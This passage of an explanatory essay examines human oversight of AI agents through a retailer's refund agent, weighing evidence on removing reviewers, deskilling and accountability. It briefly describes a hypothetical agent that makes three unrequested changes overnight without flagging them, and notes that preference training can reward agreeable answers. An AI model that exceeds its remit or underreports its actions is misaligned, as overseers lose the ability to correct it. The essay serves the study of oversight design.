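Restarting full review also requires enough people. Full review takes nine reviewers, but the exceptions stage takes only two, who can handle 240 refunds a day between them. If the retailer has let the other seven go, it can't restore full review of 1,000 refunds a day right away. It would have to limit the agent to 240 refunds a day or leave customers waiting while it trains new reviewers.

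## Removing people or changing their role

When the retailer stops reviewing every refund, seven of its nine reviewers have nothing left to review. The retailer could lay them off, give them different work, or require a person to decide some refunds however well the agent performs. Each choice has serious defenders, who disagree largely about what the reviewers were for.

### The case for removing people

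Like any other check, human review makes errors, costs money and takes time. If an automated check makes fewer errors, keeping a human reviewer as well can make results worse, because people sometimes overrule correct decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, a permission classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. A weak human check may also do harm by convincing managers that the agent is properly supervised.

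TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* cites research in which 57% of IT leaders expected to take humans out of the loop within a year. This is a forecast, and "the loop" could include tasks as different as resetting passwords and paying suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI have already automated many routine approvals in their coding agents.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that a police force can't have both the time savings of automated analysis and the safety of human judgement over that analysis, because proper review takes the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to free up. The paper presents this as a warning about relying on human review, but someone who trusts the AI could as easily conclude that the review should be removed.

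The argument is strongest where checking the AI's work takes as long as doing it. An officer verifying an AI summary of a thousand documents may have to read most of them. The argument is weaker for refunds, because a clerk can check a price in three minutes and the retailer can leave 800 of the 1,000 cases unchecked.

### The case for a different role

People may be poor at approving hundreds of similar actions but good at saying what they want, spotting a plan with the wrong aim and dealing with cases that no rule covers. On this view, a company should move them to that work. In the TechRadar article, an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks argues that people should judge outcomes, check that the agent stayed within its limits and give feedback. Agents would start by making suggestions and get more freedom as they proved reliable.

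In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT services company Cognizant, describes agents that needed a person's signature for certain transactions. As trust grows, Cognizant lets agents decide more for themselves and brings in a person when something looks out of scope. Another agent often makes that judgment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, also favours selective oversight over blanket review, but doesn't specify which cases should go to a person or who should settle disagreements.

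*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes someone who sets objectives and reviews overall performance as "over the loop". One person can oversee a huge number of decisions this way, but notices harm to individuals late. The retailer's overall error rate could be very low even if every customer with a broken half-set was underpaid. The book proposes combining arrangements, with a person in the loop for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect someone vulnerable.

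Judging outcomes also depends on what the agent reports. The TechRadar article describes a hypothetical agent that fixes a network fault overnight but also makes three other changes, broader than anyone intended. Its limits did not require it to flag them. The person reading the log the next morning sees a working network and does not investigate further.

### The case for keeping a person deciding

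People who want a human to make a decision worry about failures too rare or too new to appear in any test, and about who answers for them. Their case doesn't depend on humans doing better on average. A patient harmed by a prescription can ask a doctor to explain the decision, and a licensing board can discipline the doctor, but neither is possible with software.

*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, calls human review an essential layer in fields such as healthcare, law and finance, rather than a fallback for when automation fails. Utah's medical licensing board took a similar position on prescription renewals. Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, told TechTarget that agents can route packages alone, but that a person must make the final decision on regulatory, ethical and legal matters.

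Mitchell and colleagues add the practical point that no test can cover every sequence of actions an agent might take, because developers build agents to handle tasks that nobody spelled out in advance. Someone therefore has to judge the work as it happens.

### Do people and AI do better together?

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that compare people working with AI to people or AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 such experiments. Wilson and colleagues cite it against the idea that adding a person automatically improves results. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, code or images.

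Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two means in units of standard deviation so that researchers can combine results from different tests. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
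| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) | 0.35 worse (0.18 to 0.52) |

AI usually helped people, but on average the person or the AI working alone, whichever was stronger, did better still. The pattern held for newer systems, even though the two sets of studies barely overlap. Only 171 of the 2026 results included the AI working alone, so the last row is based on far fewer results than the total.

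The 2024 average combines gains and losses. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made results worse by 0.54. In one experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, the AI scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

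The retailer could see the same effect. If clerks review all 1,000 refunds and catch 60% of the errors, they fix 24. But if they also replaced 2.5% of the correct amounts with wrong ones, they would create 24 new errors, and the total would not fall. In the flagged queue, where errors are more common, they would have to change 9.8% of the correct refunds to wrong amounts to create as many errors as they fixed.

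These results support removing people from decisions where the AI is measurably stronger, and give some support to changing people's role. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final choice, which is roughly what an approver does. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. By 2026 there was more evidence, and dividing the work was associated with better results. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. AI agents also selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

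The analyses are much less informative about rare failures. Some experiments measured accuracy on as few as 15 images, which is too few to show how people would handle something that goes wrong once in 10,000 cases. The analyses also don't measure whether anyone can be held accountable for the result.

When a person has to decide anyway, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and it favours using AI. One example is the review of default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers who used an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and took 24 to 34% less time.

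### Does using AI wear away skill?

A person who makes decisions, or who handles only exceptions, has to stay good at the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and the date of each examination determined whether it was used. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

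The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall could have other explanations, because the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, and the patients in the two periods differed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the number of examinations at the centres also rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed up appointments for other patients. Hurried doctors might find less, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, and these are arguably the more important ones.

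Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Their skills may have declined so far that the AI couldn't make up the difference, or something else about those months may have made adenomas rarer or harder to find, with or without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way. A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9%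 to 36.3%, which was not a clear improvement after adjustment for differences between patients.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. But their result doesn't rule out a real loss. The interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and the inexperienced doctors had up to two years in which ordinary learning could have hidden any loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

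### A reviewer who rarely does the work

The colonoscopy results could understate the risk for a refund clerk, because the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI, while a clerk who only approves the agent's proposals may never price a set from scratch. The results could also overstate the risk, because a clerk can look up the rule for pricing a set, while finding a growth takes sustained visual attention. And the studies tested how well doctors worked without AI, which is related to catching an AI's mistakes but isn't the same skill.

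Loss of skill is a plausible risk that is cheap to guard against. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, recommends scheduled practice without AI and regular tests of whether reviewers can still find planted faults unaided. If each of the retailer's four part-time clerks handled two refunds a day from start to finish, at ten minutes each, the practice would cost about $53 a day. It would pay for itself if it kept the catch rate on flagged refunds 1.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be.

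Practice is harder to arrange for people who never learned the job. The industry analyst Fern Halper told TechTarget that call centres now give AI agents much of the work junior staff used to learn from, then pass the complicated exceptions to those staff. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to move people to handling exceptions, because the next generation may not have the ordinary cases that the first learned on.

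### Three objections to worrying about oversight

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents damages the skills it needs, and they answer three objections.

**People will adapt.** The objection is that the effects on attention and skill are modest, and that companies that redesign work around them will be designing for a passing phase. Mitchell and colleagues think agents demand too much of people and change too fast for people to adapt. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, since any loss among those doctors was too small to detect after the AI was gone, but a company that keeps using its agent never reaches that stage.

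Better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, may help reviewers, but they can't fix an eight-hour shift or an unqualified reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues propose several tools themselves, but they caution that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and still need an alert person to read them. The evidence on explanations is mixed. They made no clear difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

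One argument for removing human reviewers is that they will have nothing to catch if developers succeed in making agents do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also argue that a perfect agent isn't a realistic goal, because users want conflicting things and people learn what they want partly through failures. Training on human preferences doesn't solve this problem if people prefer confident, agreeable answers that make them less careful.

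Agents are improving quickly, so the point about undemonstrated capability may not last, but the point about conflicting wishes seems more durable. Even a well-meaning refund agent would still need to be told which of a customer's two grinders broke, and someone at the retailer would still have to choose a fair way to split the price of a set.

Better agents would need less review. If the refund agent's error rate fell from 4% to 0.4%, a $2 review that catches 60% of mistakes would be worthwhile only when a mistake cost more than about $833. Nearly all refunds would go through unreviewed, but a café's $3,000 claim for crushed grinders would still go to a person.

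### How fast organisations can change

A company may not be ready for an agent to work alone, even if the agent is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the technology can do. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

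They criticise the assumption that powerful AI will overcome every obstacle, but also the opposite habit of treating existing jobs and procedures as fixed and making the technology fit around them. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example of the harm this second habit can do. They accept that clinical trials slow down new drugs, but would also ask how trials could become faster.

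For the retailer, this means asking why a clerk has to approve half-sets. If the reason is that nobody has written a pricing rule, the retailer can write one, and the real issue was the missing rule rather than whether to keep the clerk. If the reason is that customers can't contest a wrong refund, the retailer should give them a way to do so before it removes the clerk.

The article announces a new research organisation and sets out its outlook, so it contains more argument than evidence. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, reported by TechTarget, 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only 21% of respondents said they had a mature way to govern them, which is consistent with the article's outlook. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, people will hand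 over checkable work to AI first.

### Responsibility without control

Keeping a person in the process so that someone is answerable can leave that person blamed for something they had little power to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers instead.

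Elish's clearest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane then reached such a steep angle that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. News reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace.

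In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

Elish doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong, or that operators always get the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer. The operators had no way to see the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Elish writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

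An approval button can put a clerk in the same position. Suppose a clerk with a quota of 200 requests sees only the agent's summary and approves a $3,000 refund that turns out to be fraudulent. The log records the clerk's name and the time of the click, but probably not the manager's decision to set the quota or the developer's decision to leave out the order history.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell whether the blame is fair. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, and control over their own attention and actions. Someone with all three can be morally responsible, but to be effective they must also want to do the job well. The clerk had the power to refuse but lacked the knowledge, and the quota may have kept them from paying enough attention.

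People seem to notice when their control isn't real. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with a crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. That reaction is reasonable, but it suggests that requiring a signature may not make reviewers careful if they have no real control.

### Which work shrinks and which grows

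People are approving fewer routine actions by AI agents, at least in programming. At OpenAI, an automated reviewer leaves only about 3 in 10,000 of the coding agent's actions for the user to decide. People may be stepping in more often during tasks, since experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more. These are measures of actions rather than jobs, and there is little direct evidence yet on how many people companies employ in each role.

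Based on the retailer's own numbers, moving from full review to reviewing the flagged refunds and carefully auditing 40 others could cut the work from 50 hours a day to about 17. But auditing, which didn't exist before, would take 6.7 of those hours, enough for a full-time job. The new job would also be harder, because an auditor has to find the errors that clerks would miss.

### What each role needs

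The table applies the conditions from Sterz and colleagues to the remaining roles and adds the skill each role requires. The roles are for the refund agent, but most would suit other agents too.

| Role | Authority | Information | Time | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal setter, who writes the policy and the agent's limits | Change the rules, lower the caps, suspend the agent | Errors and losses by type of case; complaints; clerks' corrections | A few hours a month, and more before each new version | Knows the business, the law and what customers will accept |
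| Plan judge, who agrees the approach to a large or unusual job | Reject or rewrite the plan, and stop work that departs from it | The original request, the agent's assumptions, and any later change to the plan | Minutes, before the agent acts | Can recognise a good result and a missing step |
| Exception handler, who settles flagged cases | Choose any outcome the policy allows, and ask for a new rule | The original order and the reason for the flag, before the agent's answer | No quota per case | Regular practice on ordinary refunds |
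| Accountable decider, who approves costly or irreversible actions | Refuse or delay without penalty | Full records from a source other than the agent | As long as a competent person needs to reach their own view | A relevant qualification, and a measured catch rate |
| Live monitor, who watches the agent run | Stop the agent immediately | Alerts that separate harmful actions from merely unusual ones | Enough warning to act before the harm; short shifts | Has practised stopping the agent and taking over |
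| Outcome auditor, who checks finished work | Reopen cases and restore full review | A random sample that includes approved cases, with a record of every action | About ten minutes a case | Better at refunds than the clerks, and independent of them |

Time is probably the easiest of these to neglect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that when an action can't wait as long as a competent reviewer needs, a company should control it with preset limits instead of queuing it for review. For the retailer, that could mean capping automatic refunds during a busy holiday week and holding larger claims until someone has time to read them.

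The table leaves out motivation because that depends on how the company treats people in these roles. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, suggests that overseers are more likely to want to do the job well if they find it satisfying and can see that their contribution matters. A clerk who reports a bad pricing rule and sees the retailer fix it has a reason to keep reading the requests.
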